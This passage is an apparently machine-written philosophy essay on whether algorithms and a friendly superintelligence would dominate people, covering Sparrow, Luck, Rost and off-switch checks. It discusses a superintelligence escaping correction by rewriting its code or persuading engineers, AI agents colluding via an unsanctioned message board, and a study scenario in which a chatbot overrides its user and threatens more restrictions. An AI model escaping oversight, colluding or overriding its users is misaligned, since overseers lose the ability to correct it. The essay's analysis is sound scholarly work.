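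On a tool-based account like Muldoon and Raekstad's, the bosses dominate in both cases. Varoufakis's own imagery suggests this too. Cadwalladr (2023), in *Long interview with Carole Cadwalladr for the Observer Guardian on my Technofeudalism*, quotes his description of a town where a man called Jeff owns every building and everyone sees different shops because of "an algorithm that dances to Jeff's tune". If the algorithm does what Jeff wants, then Jeff is the one who dominates the people in the town.

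The word "technofeudal" can also be read systemically, to mean that the whole arrangement dominates people. Varoufakis says that companies become Amazon's "vassals" once they depend on its cloud computing and can't afford to switch. But Roberts describes an impersonal market that nobody controls, and Varoufakis thinks that Jeff's town only looks like a market. The town is closer to Butte under the Anaconda company, where workers knew who had power over them. A systemic account still helps explain which laws and habits let one company get into this position.

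For the warehouse as Varoufakis describes it, blaming Amazon seems right, and both the agent-based and tool-based accounts support it. The two accounts are harder to reconcile when nobody is in charge of the software. Muldoon and Raekstad mention Blunt's story of a legislator who sets up a regime run by automata and dies soon after. They call this algorithmic domination because the automata subject people to uncontrolled power, but they leave open whether domination always requires an agent.

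| Account | Warehouse software with no aims | AI agent doing the same job | Automata whose maker has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based | Amazon dominates | Amazon dominates, and the AI agent may too | Nobody dominates, unless the automata are agents or living people could stop them |
| Tool-based | Amazon's owners and managers dominate | Amazon's owners and managers dominate | Nobody dominates, unless living people keep the automata running |
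| Systemic | The arrangement dominates | The arrangement dominates | The regime dominates |

Muldoon and Raekstad expect the tool-based account to survive even if software comes to need almost no human intervention, because the bosses choose to introduce it and keep it running. This is convincing as long as the bosses could stop it. If a company lost the ability to stop its AI agent, the company would still be to blame for having started it, but the workers would depend on the agent's decisions rather than the company's. A theory that treats every machine as somebody's tool could not describe their position.

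## Judging a friendly superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Its builders might be no more able to stop it than anyone else, so it might make little sense to call it their tool. Much research aims to ensure that such a machine would be friendly, meaning it would care about people and their interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that friendliness wouldn't be enough, because the machine would still be people's master.

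Sparrow's argument treats the machine as a kind master. His reasons, arranged roughly as in Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), are as follows.

1. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any choice that people make.
2. Nobody could stop it, because it could outwit every attempt to limit its power.
3. An agent that can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them, even if it is kind and leaves them alone.
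4. So a superintelligence would dominate people, however kind it was.
5. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
6. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow borrows step 2 from the researchers he is criticising. They want the machine to be friendly because they expect that nobody could restrain it if it weren't. If people could restrain it, its friendliness would matter less, and so would Sparrow's objection to relying on that friendliness.

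Luck explains why the argument matters by comparing it to a decision about flying. Most of us board planes, although a few crash, because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for were a hijacking, with everyone released after a few traumatic days, we could decide to stay at home without working out the odds of a crash. If Sparrow is right, a friendly superintelligence is like the hijacking, so we needn't estimate how likely the machine is to be friendly before deciding not to build it. This assumes that going without the machine isn't worse. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept such a machine, but he wants them to see it as a threat rather than a promise.

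### Humanity as a pet

The comparison with pets comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea, saying that we want "to be the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time.

Sparrow thinks this overlooks what being a pet involves. A dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as its owner allows, and it tries to please its owner so that it keeps being fed. People living under a superintelligence would have a similar reason to please it. They would try to guess what it wanted and avoid annoying it, and they would find it hard to make plans without wondering how it might react. Sparrow expects many women and many employees to recognise this from their own lives. People in that position would fail Pettit's eyeball test.

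The comparison isn't perfect, because most dog owners don't think they are wronging their dogs. A dog has few, if any, plans for its life that its owner overrules. People do have such plans, so being in a dog's position would be worse for them.

Enjoying the arrangement, as somebody like Wozniak might, wouldn't make a person any freer. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) holds that a hindrance makes a person less free even if they welcome it. Otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison life. He says that even a welcome offer reduces a person's freedom in the same way as a penalty if they can't reject it. So a superintelligence that cured everyone's short sight overnight, without letting anyone decline, would be interfering with them, though most people would be delighted.

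### Acting in people's interests and asking them first

Sparrow argues that a machine that interfered with us only when doing so was in our interests would still dominate us, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it when we disagreed. Pettit's earlier definition also required something to force the powerful to track people's interests, and nothing would force the machine to do so. Luck points out that even if the machine understood our interests better than we do, as it well might, this wouldn't satisfy Pettit, who regards paternalism, in which one party acts on its own reading of another's interests, as a clear example of domination.

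The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more promising proposal. The machine could ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to bring it about, so that it would carry out decisions without making them. Sparrow sees some merit in this and agrees that people can often use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says a government leaves its citizens free only if its power is "hostage to reason". It must listen to them and lose power if it fails to convince them, and in the last resort they can overthrow it. A superintelligence could listen carefully to everyone and still do as it liked.

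An example Simpson takes from Pettit helps show what consultation would have to include. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend's refusal to hand it over tonight interferes with the drinker's choice, but on the drinker's own terms, so it isn't domination. If the friend kept the key out of spite, or even for the drinker's own good, that would be domination.

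People could put a superintelligence in charge of the electricity grid on similar terms, with a right to take back control at a month's notice. The drinker can call a locksmith if the friend won't cooperate, but if nobody could recover the grid without the machine's cooperation, people could use that right only if the machine let them. Sparrow seems right about both proposals as long as step 2 is true.

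### Building a machine that could never want to do harm

The proposal to build a machine that could never want to harm anyone is harder to answer. Sparrow imagines a superintelligence that wants from the start to serve humanity and never wants to change its own motives. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but says we would still be subject to the machine's whims as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. For us to be free, the machine would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

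Pettit accepts that an internal obstacle can remove domination, but only if it makes the powerful party unable to interfere. His example, as Simpson reports, is a phobia. A moral conviction isn't enough, because people who believe that interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness of will or malice. Lovett is stricter and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that the powerful can even reduce domination by regulating themselves.

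A phobia stops people from doing what they want, while a conviction affects what they want. A man who is terrified of dogs can't make himself open the gate to a garden with a dog in it, however much he wants to go in. A woman who stays out because she thinks trespassing is wrong could walk in as soon as she changed her mind. A fixed motivation would affect what the machine wants, so on this test it looks like a conviction, which supports Sparrow.

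Pettit discounts convictions because people can lose them or act against them, but this reason doesn't apply to every machine. Suppose that no argument, accident or tampering could change what a machine wants, and that it never acts against its own wishes. Saying that it could harm us if it wanted to is then very close to saying that a different machine could harm us. It would be strange for a republican to insist that this machine had us at its mercy.

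So a good deal depends on how firmly the motivation is fixed. Imagine three machines that each control a town's water supply:

- A *trained* machine cares about the townspeople because its training made it care. It has never cut off their water and probably never will. This is a reliable disposition, just like the kind master's.
- A *self-guarding* machine also wants to go on caring, and protects its values against change. It is like a kind master who avoids bad company in case it corrupts him. The townspeople are safer, but what protects them is still the machine's goodwill.
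- A *blocked* machine can't carry out any plan that cuts off the water, even if it wants to, because the plan always fails before it reaches the valves. This works like a phobia, and it removes the machine's power over the water for as long as it lasts.

The blocked machine might regain its power. A man with a phobia of dogs can see a therapist or send somebody else into the garden. Similarly, a superintelligence might rewrite its own program, build a second machine without the block, or talk an engineer into closing the valves. To disable the machine, the block would have to cover every such route, including those no human had thought of. If the machine could remove the block and merely didn't want to, the town would still depend on its goodwill. If the manufacturer could remove the block with an update, the town would be in the manufacturer's power.

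To end domination under Pettit's definition, the block has to prevent uncontrolled interference, whether or not it does harm. A machine that could never want to harm people might still be permanently paternalistic, hiding upsetting news from them or choosing their careers when it thought this was good for them. Sparrow adds that fixing the machine's motives would make mistakes more dangerous, because nobody could correct a machine that started with a wrong idea of people's interests.

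A fixed motivation is usually just a very reliable disposition. It could count as a barrier if nothing, including the machine itself, could undo it, and if it stopped the machine from interfering with people as well as harming them. Nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence with such a motivation.

### Whether such a machine would still be an agent

Sparrow also says it is unclear whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be truly intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are still agents. Sparrow could answer that the machine would lack many more desires than this. But on the usual philosophical conception, God can't have any immoral or irrational desires, and philosophers of religion still generally regard God as an agent.

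Luck's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. List's test for agency is whether goals explain what a system does. A machine whose goal could never change might still choose among thousands of ways to pursue it, and we would predict its behaviour by asking which way served the goal best.

The doubt about agency wouldn't help Sparrow even if it were justified. If fixing the machine's desires stopped it from being an agent, it couldn't dominate anyone under Pettit's definition, although its operators still might. If it remained an agent but couldn't interfere, it wouldn't dominate anyone either. Step 4 fails in both cases, so Sparrow has to rely on his claim that nobody could build such a machine.

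### The comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God, who needn't be the God of any particular religion. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning free of non-rational influences. Such a being would know which action was best and would always do it, so its goodness follows from its other qualities. Luck's test requires only that this being could intervene in the world, even if it never has.

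God would then have power over all our choices, and nobody could stop God from using it. Each of Sparrow's answers about the machine seems to apply to God too. Neither being benevolent nor listening to our prayers would make God less of a master, since we couldn't remove God if we disagreed with the response. We couldn't look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist, whether or not they believe in God. Luck expects this conclusion to surprise many of Pettit's admirers.

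A republican could accept the conclusion. If a slave to the gentlest man in the world is still a slave, as Sidney wrote, it isn't obvious why a gentler and much stronger master should be an exception. A superintelligence also differs from God in that people can decide whether to build it, and creating one's own master may be especially foolish.

Alternatively, a republican could deny that God dominates. Pettit discounts moral convictions because people are weak or malicious, and Swinburne's God can't be either. This avoids Luck's conclusion, but it also makes an exception for any machine whose goodness is equally unfailing. That exception might not help much in practice, because Swinburne's God is good by nature, while a machine's goodness would depend on whether its engineers did their job properly.

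Luck also finds a 1997 passage where Pettit seems friendlier to such rulers. Pettit worried that his proposals for a free state might be an unattainable wish-list, which perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain. Luck admits this may be just a rhetorical device, but thinks the device works only because such creatures seem better suited than humans to running a free state.

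That may be true, but Pettit was wondering who could maintain a system of checks on power. His machine-like creatures would presumably work within that system, as incorruptible officials whom others could still dismiss. The passage therefore gives some support to Sparks and Jayaram's hopes for automated officials, but much less to the idea of a ruler that nobody could remove.

### Luck's case for optimal freedom

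Luck argues against step 5, the claim that people should not want anything to dominate them, by comparing two futures. Luck does not use the comparison with God to deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.

In both futures, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to create technologies that transform human beings. Despite the machine's efforts, people become decadent and then fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

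The future in which the machine stops the attack is clearly better, even though the machine dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want a machine that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all. We should therefore want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference when it is right, rather than *maximal* freedom.

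Luck doesn't think that preventing a wrong always justifies interfering. It would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom to bring up the child matters more than preventing that wrong. A superintelligence could presumably judge borderline cases better than we can.

Parenting is also Luck's everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power would deprive children of good care and of intimacy with their parents. She therefore accepts some domination but wants as little of it as possible. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

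Comparing the two futures doesn't show that freedom is less important than Sparrow thought, because the worse future contains a great deal of domination. Humanity dominates every alien it doesn't kill, and a republican who cares about the aliens' freedom can prefer the other future for that reason. Nor do Pettit's basic liberties include a liberty to destroy one's neighbours. The story does show that humanity may need restraint, but courts restrain people while other institutions restrain the courts. Luck could answer that nothing could restrain a superintelligence, so people in the story have to choose between an unchecked machine and an unchecked humanity. The argument then applies only when those are the only choices.

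The appeal to parents has a similar weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit agrees that both caring and uncaring parents would dominate their children in a state of nature. But in most societies, a teacher or doctor who suspects abuse can report it, and a court can remove the child. Parental power also ends when the child grows up. Nobody could remove humanity from a superintelligence's care, and the machine might never judge humanity ready to govern itself. The example supports giving limited power to a machine that somebody else can overrule, which isn't the kind of machine Sparrow and Luck disagree about.

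Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. Luck also accepts that people would be less free as a result, but denies that this is always bad, because it might not be if the right kind of agent were dominating them. The same would apply to an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but was wise and kind enough to do so only when it should. Luck still says that building a superintelligence may well be very bad, and isn't confident that even a friendly one would be the right kind of agent.

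Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reject the idea of being "rightly dominated" by a machine. They think the approach is highly problematic if we understand how the machine works, and even more so if we don't. Ignorance would make it worse because somebody has to judge whether an interference was right, and if people can't follow the machine's reasons, only the machine can judge. People might be unable to tell a machine that interfered for good reasons from one that was confidently mistaken.

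### Whether better institutions could remove the domination

If friendliness isn't enough, the usual republican remedy is to design better institutions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether this would work for a superintelligence with limited legal authority. Its task might be to verify that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution would restrict it to that task, human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and its authority would lapse unless they regularly renewed it. Rost also assumes that the machine is trying to do its job.

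Rost argues that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people. When an existing institution dominates people, reformers can change its mandate, supervise it more closely or replace its officials. These remedies depend on supervisors being able to judge its work. Legislators who oversee a central bank can see whether inflation is on target, and they have economists to help them question the bankers. If the institution were far more capable than they were, they might not be able to tell whether it was doing well. They might also be unable to suspend it, even if the constitution allowed them to. The domination would then come from the gap in capability, not from a fault in the institution's design, so the usual prescription of reform "loses its target".

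The gap would also weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank may be secretive, but it can still have to answer to a committee, and politicians can appoint new people to run it. Supervisors would struggle to judge a superintelligence's work, which would make it harder for them to assess its explanations, question it and penalize it effectively. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would therefore help less than one might expect.

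Rost considers how such a machine might remain correctable. It might sincerely value accepting correction, but ensuring that is the original problem of building a friendly machine. Its architecture might prevent it from escaping correction, but nobody has demonstrated this at the necessary level of capability. It might be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Rost adds that the machine might conclude for itself that accepting correction was the best way to keep people's trust. That would be welcome, but for a republican it is only another kind of goodwill, since the machine could change its mind.

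Ability becomes power over people only when it comes with some means of affecting them, such as access to their water supply or bank accounts, so the gap in capability does not seem to be the source of domination by itself. A chess program may be vastly better than its owner at chess without being able to do anything to the owner, and a prisoner may be much cleverer than the guards and remain in prison. A superintelligence might persuade someone to give it the means, so the gap would make them much harder to withhold. But until that happens, reformers can limit its power by deciding what to connect it to.

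People can also have a check on a powerful party without understanding its reasoning. I can't follow a surgeon's reasoning in detail, but I can refuse the operation. I am safe from the surgeon's power because my refusal works, though I may need advice to know when to refuse. The greater worry about a superintelligence is that it could get around a refusal, or keep anyone from thinking of refusing.

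One objection to Rost's argument is that it was bound to produce this result, because it applies standards designed for relations between humans to something that by definition far exceeds any human. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged, and that a failure may reveal a limitation of the theory as well as a problem with the machine. For domination, Rost thinks we need a new theory of what control could mean between such unequal parties. That may not be necessary, because Pettit's theory already clearly implies that people would be dominated, though it doesn't offer a remedy.

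Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. This resembles the separation of powers, but it would protect people only if the machines didn't combine against them. The OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board are a reason for caution. If the machines restrained one another only because they wanted to, people would be much like Simpson's slave with three masters, who was safe as long as no two joined forces.

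### Losing control without gaining a master

People often describe the danger of advanced AI as a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is primarily about getting what we want and only secondarily about directing other things. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

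Chin and his co-authors think control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They must be able to find out what is happening, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the different parts of an organisation must fit together well enough.

Each of these can fail without a machine taking charge. For example, if people swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, the courts may no longer be able to do their work. People would then have lost control in this sense without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues also think people could keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems directly.

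Pettit uses "control" differently, to mean a power over somebody else's choice that an agent can have without using it. He imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any at will. People who walk through the doors do so only because the doorkeeper lets them.

A friendly superintelligence could leave people with control in Chin and his co-authors' sense while having standby control over them in Pettit's. People would set their own goals and achieve them, perhaps more often than ever before, but the machine could stop them whenever it liked. Whether people have control in the first sense depends on what "reliably" means, which Chin and his co-authors leave to the context. The machine's friendliness is enough if "reliably" means that people will very probably succeed, but they have already lost control if it means that they would succeed even if the machine turned against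 them. The options B could expect to have differ from the options B could count on in the same way.

Chin and his co-authors also don't count people as controlling a goal that they would achieve without doing anything. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example. If a superintelligence met every human need before anyone acted, people might no longer control whether their needs were met. This may be partly why people dislike Wozniak's idea of a pet's life. The complaint is different from domination, since someone could have it even about a machine they could switch off.

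### Which checks would be enough

The verdicts in the table come from applying two accounts of domination to some checks on a superintelligence. On Pettit's control account, people must share control over a power to avoid being dominated by it, while on Lovett's 2010 rules account, effective public rules are enough.

| Check | Control account | Rules account |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is kind | Not enough | Not enough |
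| It publishes rules for itself and always follows them | Not enough | Not enough, because it is only regulating itself |
| A built-in block on interference that nothing can undo | Enough for the choices it covers | Enough if everyone knows what it covers |
| A working off switch that a company can use as it likes | Not enough, because the company dominates | Not enough, for the same reason |
| A working off switch that the company must use by public, enforced rules | Not enough unless people share control over the company | Enough |
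| A working off switch under citizens' equal control | Enough | Enough if public rules govern its use |
| Other superintelligences that enforce a published charter | Not enough unless people control the enforcers | Depends on what keeps the enforcers reliable |

A machine that follows its own published rules is a hard case for the rules account. It might be more predictable than any court, and people could plan their lives around it. Lovett's definition includes goals among the things that can constrain power. But he doesn't accept self-regulation, so on his account something other than the machine's own will must hold it to its rules.

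It is unclear who would enforce the charter against its enforcers. Human institutions have this problem too, since judges have to be willing to apply the law. But if one judge refuses, others can overrule or remove that judge, so people don't depend on any one judge's goodwill. If there were only a few superintelligences, they might be able to end the charter's protection just by agreeing among themselves.

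An off switch is a check on the machine only if people can bear the consequences of using it. If hospitals and food deliveries depended on the machine, switching it off might do more damage than anything it threatened to do. The machine would then have power over people for much the same reason that an employer has power over a worker who can't afford to lose the job. People would need to keep other ways of running these services, even if the machine ran them better.

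Anyone who accepts step 2 will say no switch would work against a superintelligence. On both accounts, that leaves only the built-in block, which Sparrow doubts anyone could build. Someone who rejects step 2 has to show that the switch would work even if the machine resisted. Switching off a cooperative machine every morning wouldn't show this, because a kind master might also let his slaves lock him in his room.

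## Whether the definitions keep the ordinary meaning of the word

On Pettit's definition, a superintelligence that knew its own power and that nobody could stop would dominate people even if it spent all its time doing arithmetic. Someone who heard that machines were going to dominate humanity would expect the machines to use their power over people. This difference doesn't make the definition a bad one, but a reader who misses it may mistake a claim about what a machine could do for a prediction of what it will do.

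### What people mean by "dominate"

In everyday English, to dominate people usually means to rule or subdue them. An empire dominates its neighbours, and a man dominates a meeting by talking over everybody else. A company dominates a market when it has most of the customers, even if it won them just by selling something better. When a tower dominates a skyline or work dominates someone's life, the word means only that one thing is much more noticeable or important than the rest.

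People who study animals call one hen dominant over another if the other gives way to it at the feeder. The two have usually fought at some point, and the other hen behaves differently because of it. After that, a threat from the dominant hen may be enough.

In game theory, "domination" applies to strategies, not people. One strategy dominates another if it gives a player a better result whatever the other players do. If a shop makes more money by advertising whether or not its rival advertises, then advertising dominates not advertising. This meaning does not involve power over anyone. A slave who does better by obeying, whatever mood the master is in, has a dominant strategy, even though the master dominates the slave in the ordinary sense.

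The republican sense of domination is closest to ruling people, but republicans think someone can dominate people without actually ruling them. Their critics think this leaves out the main thing people mean by the word.

### Power that nobody uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the criticism with an imagined history of Columbus, and credits the underlying point to Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*. Suppose Columbus had sailed around the edges of the Americas and gone home without landing. He would have had the power to exploit and destroy the societies there without ever using it. Few people would call this European domination. If it isn't, then perhaps the actual European domination was the harm that Europeans did to people who couldn't resist, not their ability to do it.

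Pettit could answer that a few ships' crews were not ready to conquer a continent, and that a captain who never landed might not know whom he could harm. But that answer doesn't cover a large, well-informed fleet that anchors offshore for a week and then leaves. It still sounds odd to say that the fleet dominated the people on shore that week, though not to say that they were at its mercy. A better answer is that "European domination" names a long series of events, so a history without those events can't be a history of European domination, even if some of the people on shore were in the fleet's power.

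Katz asks whether people alive now dominate future generations by changing the climate, and distinguishes an "outcome" conception of domination from a "relational" one. Katz thinks both conceptions can make sense even when the two parties are never alive at the same time, but only if we define domination differently from how Pettit and Lovett do.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would restrict domination to "actual or attempted arbitrary interference", as Gädeke reports. If the capacity to interfere were enough, Friedman argues, any persuasive person would dominate the gullible, because he could talk them out of their savings. A state that wanted to reduce domination might then have a reason to make people less persuasive, which would be undesirable. Jeremy Waldron makes a related criticism. He thinks the prospect of interference is what matters, and that capacities are relevant only for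 working out how probable interference is. This is close to the non-interference view.

Other critics say that victims of domination also object to the character of the people who dominate them. The political theorist Melvin Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who wanted protection from white Americans' power but also wanted white Americans to stop regarding black people as worth less. Rogers argues that the law can protect people whose worth their society already accepts, but that legal penalties alone can't repair a denial of worth. Friedman's definition would miss this complaint too, since people can hold others in contempt without interfering with them.

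### Carers who could do harm

Friedman and Eva Kittay, both feminist philosophers, also worry about what the republican definition implies about care. A nurse could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it, or throw him down the stairs instead of helping him up. She would never do either, but if being able to is enough for domination, she dominates him. Most people would find it insulting to tell her so. Kittay holds that unequal power is domination only if the carer abuses it, by violating moral standards or acting against the patient's best interests.

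The objection depends on the sense in which the nurse could do these things. She is physically able to, but she would lose her job and probably go to prison. List and Valentini suggest considering what people can do without risking punishment from others in their society. By that standard, the nurse can't harm her patient at will. Victoria Costa's *Is Neo‐Republicanism Bad for Women?* (2013) defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against feminist objections. On her view, laws against abuse at home reduce domination even though abuse remains possible.

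This answer works for a nurse on a busy ward, but not for a carer who looks after a bedridden man in a house nobody visits, since nobody would find out what she did. Republicans have to say she dominates him, however devoted she is, while Kittay would deny it. I might hesitate to say she "dominates" him because it sounds like an accusation, and she has done nothing wrong. But the man does have a complaint against whoever could have arranged for someone to look in on him and didn't. If "dominates" means only that he is at her mercy, the republican verdict seems right.

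### Fear and flattery

A definition that requires actual interference has trouble with some ordinary cases. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boss can dismiss workers at will. He has never dismissed or even threatened one particular worker, but she has watched him dismiss others, so she does whatever he tells her. Most people would say he dominates her. Friedman could agree only by counting their dismissals as interference with her.

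The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg offers a compromise. Past uses of power can shape a relationship for a long time, so perhaps domination requires that somebody has used the power, though not necessarily recently or on you. This fits the worker, and also how dominance works among hens. But it is unclear how recent the last dismissal must be, and how similar the dismissed workers must be to her. It is also unclear whether a kind master dominates his slaves in a society where no master has ever been cruel. No slave society has been like that, so people have never had to decide what to call such a master.

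Costa adds the case of women who avoid violence by "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance". If domination requires actual or attempted interference, a wife who always keeps her husband in a good mood is not dominated, and she owes her freedom to her skill at pleasing him. Laborde (2024) describes people with kindly masters behaving the same way, trying to anticipate the master's wishes and lowering their own ambitions.

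The examples of the worker and the wife support counting unused power as domination when it changes how people live. They give less support to Pettit's whole definition, which also covers power that has no effects. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without ever suspecting it, and in that case they neither flatter nor fear whoever has power over them. Ordinary usage seems to support the republicans about power that people know about and adjust to, but much less about power that nobody notices.

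Another definition falls between the two sides. The abstract of *On Domination and Subordination*, a talk from Washington University in St. Louis, defines domination as "the enforcement of inferiority" and subordination as assigned inferiority. Enforcing sounds like an activity, which fits the everyday sense. But police officers can enforce a speed limit by standing beside the road, without stopping anyone, so this definition might include some unused power.

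### The bully who chooses his victims

In *Sobre la no-dominación*, Shapiro (2012) imagines a playground bully who could beat any of the smaller children but is well known for beating only the black ones. Shapiro doubts that the bully dominates the others. He makes the same point about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who could have interfered in the lives of many Americans in the 1950s but mainly threatened those on the left. Shapiro argues that saying McCarthy dominated all of them would trivialise the situation of the people who had good reason to fear him.

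As another example, the United States can interfere with Cuba, Mexico, Canada and Fiji. It has coerced Cuba for decades and sometimes pressures Mexico. Canada is an ally that mostly shares its outlook, and it has none of these relationships with Fiji. A definition based only on capacity treats all four relationships alike.

Shapiro admits that his distinction between domination and the potential for it may sound semantic, but he thinks it has important consequences. One is that people who focus on capacities may overlook how power can protect others. The strongest child in the playground might be known for defending weaker ones, and that reputation might deter a bully or encourage his victims to report him.

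A republican can say that the bully dominates all the smaller children, because he could change his mind about whom to beat, and that the black children are much worse off because he also beats them. Shapiro's example is a serious problem only for someone who thinks domination is the sole wrong a bully can do. Ingham and Lovett's test may give the same result as Shapiro, that the other children are not dominated, because everyone already knows that the bully leaves them alone. But it seems wrong that a reputation could remove the bully's power, just as it does with a master whose kindness is common knowledge.

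Shapiro doesn't always keep to his own distinction. He compares a millionaire's wife who would lose millions in a divorce with a wife who would be left in extreme poverty. He calls both marriages relationships of domination, though he considers the second worse, and he doesn't say that either husband has done anything. He also agrees with Pettit that a capacity to interfere often matters more than interference, and that institutions should control it. So he and Pettit disagree more about when to use the word "domination" than about what is wrong with these relationships. Shapiro also thinks Pettit pays too little attention to how serious different kinds of domination are.

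### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers usually rely on their own sense of how people use "domination" and "freedom". *Freedom from what?* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about "freedom" from two online studies. Some of the stories used in them include a "counterfactual intervener", who would make a person act in a certain way if the person were going to do anything else, but never has to step in. That person's situation is quite like living under someone who has power but doesn't use it.

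*Freedom From What?* found that participants who said the person was free were thinking about whether anything constrained the person, while those who said the person was not free were thinking about whether the outcome was inevitable. The two groups had different questions in mind, much as Berlin and Pettit do when they consider a kind master's slaves, so they may not have disagreed about the story.

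These studies were about free will and moral responsibility, not politics, and the intervener in them differs from a kind master. Pettit says that an agent who would block an option if you chose it controls you actively, whereas a "standby" controller could block it but might not. A kind master is a standby controller. If people disagree about whether someone is free under an intervener who would certainly stop them, we can't assume that they would all call a kind master's slaves unfree. But nearly everyone might call them unfree because they are described as slaves.

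*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) also offers some evidence about machines that push people around. Banks interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations with a chatbot. In one, a worker asks for some leisure activity, but the AI blocks everything except work for 48 hours so that the worker will meet a deadline. When the worker protests, the AI refuses to give in and threatens more restrictions if the worker tries to get around the block.

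Banks labelled this scenario "oppression" and asked participants to say in their own words what was happening and whether it was good or bad, moral or immoral. This doesn't test how they use the word "domination". Their criticisms mostly matched the moral problem each conversation was meant to illustrate, but for all seven conversations, some of the criticism was that the AI wasn't doing its job or was being socially jarring. A person could object to the 48-hour block only because they think a tool should do what its user asks.

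Banks began with more general questions. About a third of the participants mentioned bad behaviour when describing what chatbots are and how they use them, and half did when giving their general opinion of them. Their complaints included inaccuracy and intrusiveness, and one participant said Microsoft's Copilot felt "very needy". These are not much like complaints about a master, but Banks cites earlier research in which people generally blamed AI systems more than humans for similar behaviour. People seem willing to blame a program, even if Sparks and Jayaram are right that resenting one makes no sense.

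The AI in Banks's scenario uses its power, so it would dominate the worker under almost any definition that lets a machine dominate people. To test the republican definition, researchers would need to describe a boss or a machine with unchecked power and vary only whether it had ever used that power. They would also have to ask separately whether it dominated people, whether those people were free and whether they had a complaint, because the same person might give different answers to these questions.

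### Whether markets and machines literally dominate

When people say that the market dominates farmers, they may mean only that prices affect farmers' decisions more than anything else does. This can be literally true, just as work can dominate someone's life, but it isn't in itself a complaint. They may also mean that the market is like a master, a comparison Roberts finds in Marx. A slave can't act on his own view of what is best, and neither can a producer who has to make whatever is most profitable. The producer also can't argue with the market, because offering better or cheaper goods is only a way of competing in it.

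These similarities are real, but they do not show that the market literally dominates anyone, because a good metaphor needs real similarities too. Whether the market literally dominates people depends on whether domination requires an agent. Jaarte quotes Pettit as saying that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever". Jaarte tests this with capital flight, in which investors, by moving their money, can stop a government from adopting policies that most people want. This power resembles a king's veto, but no single agent or organised team has it, so it is not domination on Pettit's definition.

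If domination means being subject to somebody's will, a king's veto is literally a case of it, since the king can decide not to use the veto. Capital flight resembles domination, but nobody can decide on behalf of all the investors to leave their money where it is. The resemblance may still matter a great deal, because voters lose the policy whether a king vetoes it or investors move their money.

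The political theorist Sharon Krause recalls that her mother told her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. One could say that patriarchal norms dominated both of them, or that people, some more powerful than her mother, dominated them through those norms. Republican theorists prefer the second description. Theorists like Gädeke, who think a system can dominate people, can use the first literally.

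Whether "dominate" keeps its ordinary meaning when applied to a machine depends on the machine. If warehouse software has no aims, "the software dominates the workers" is either short for saying that the company does or a claim about the whole arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the "decisions" of such software in quotation marks, presumably because it doesn't decide anything the way a supervisor does. If a machine acts on purpose and knows what it can do to people, it can dominate them as literally as a person can. Some people would still resist saying so because they think of machines as tools, but they would be misunderstanding what the machine is, not what the word means.

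### Sharpening a word for a purpose

Theorists may give a familiar word a more exact meaning. In physics, for example, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it. A republican could likewise say that "domination" is a technical term, and that it doesn't matter if people would hesitate to apply it to Columbus or a carer.

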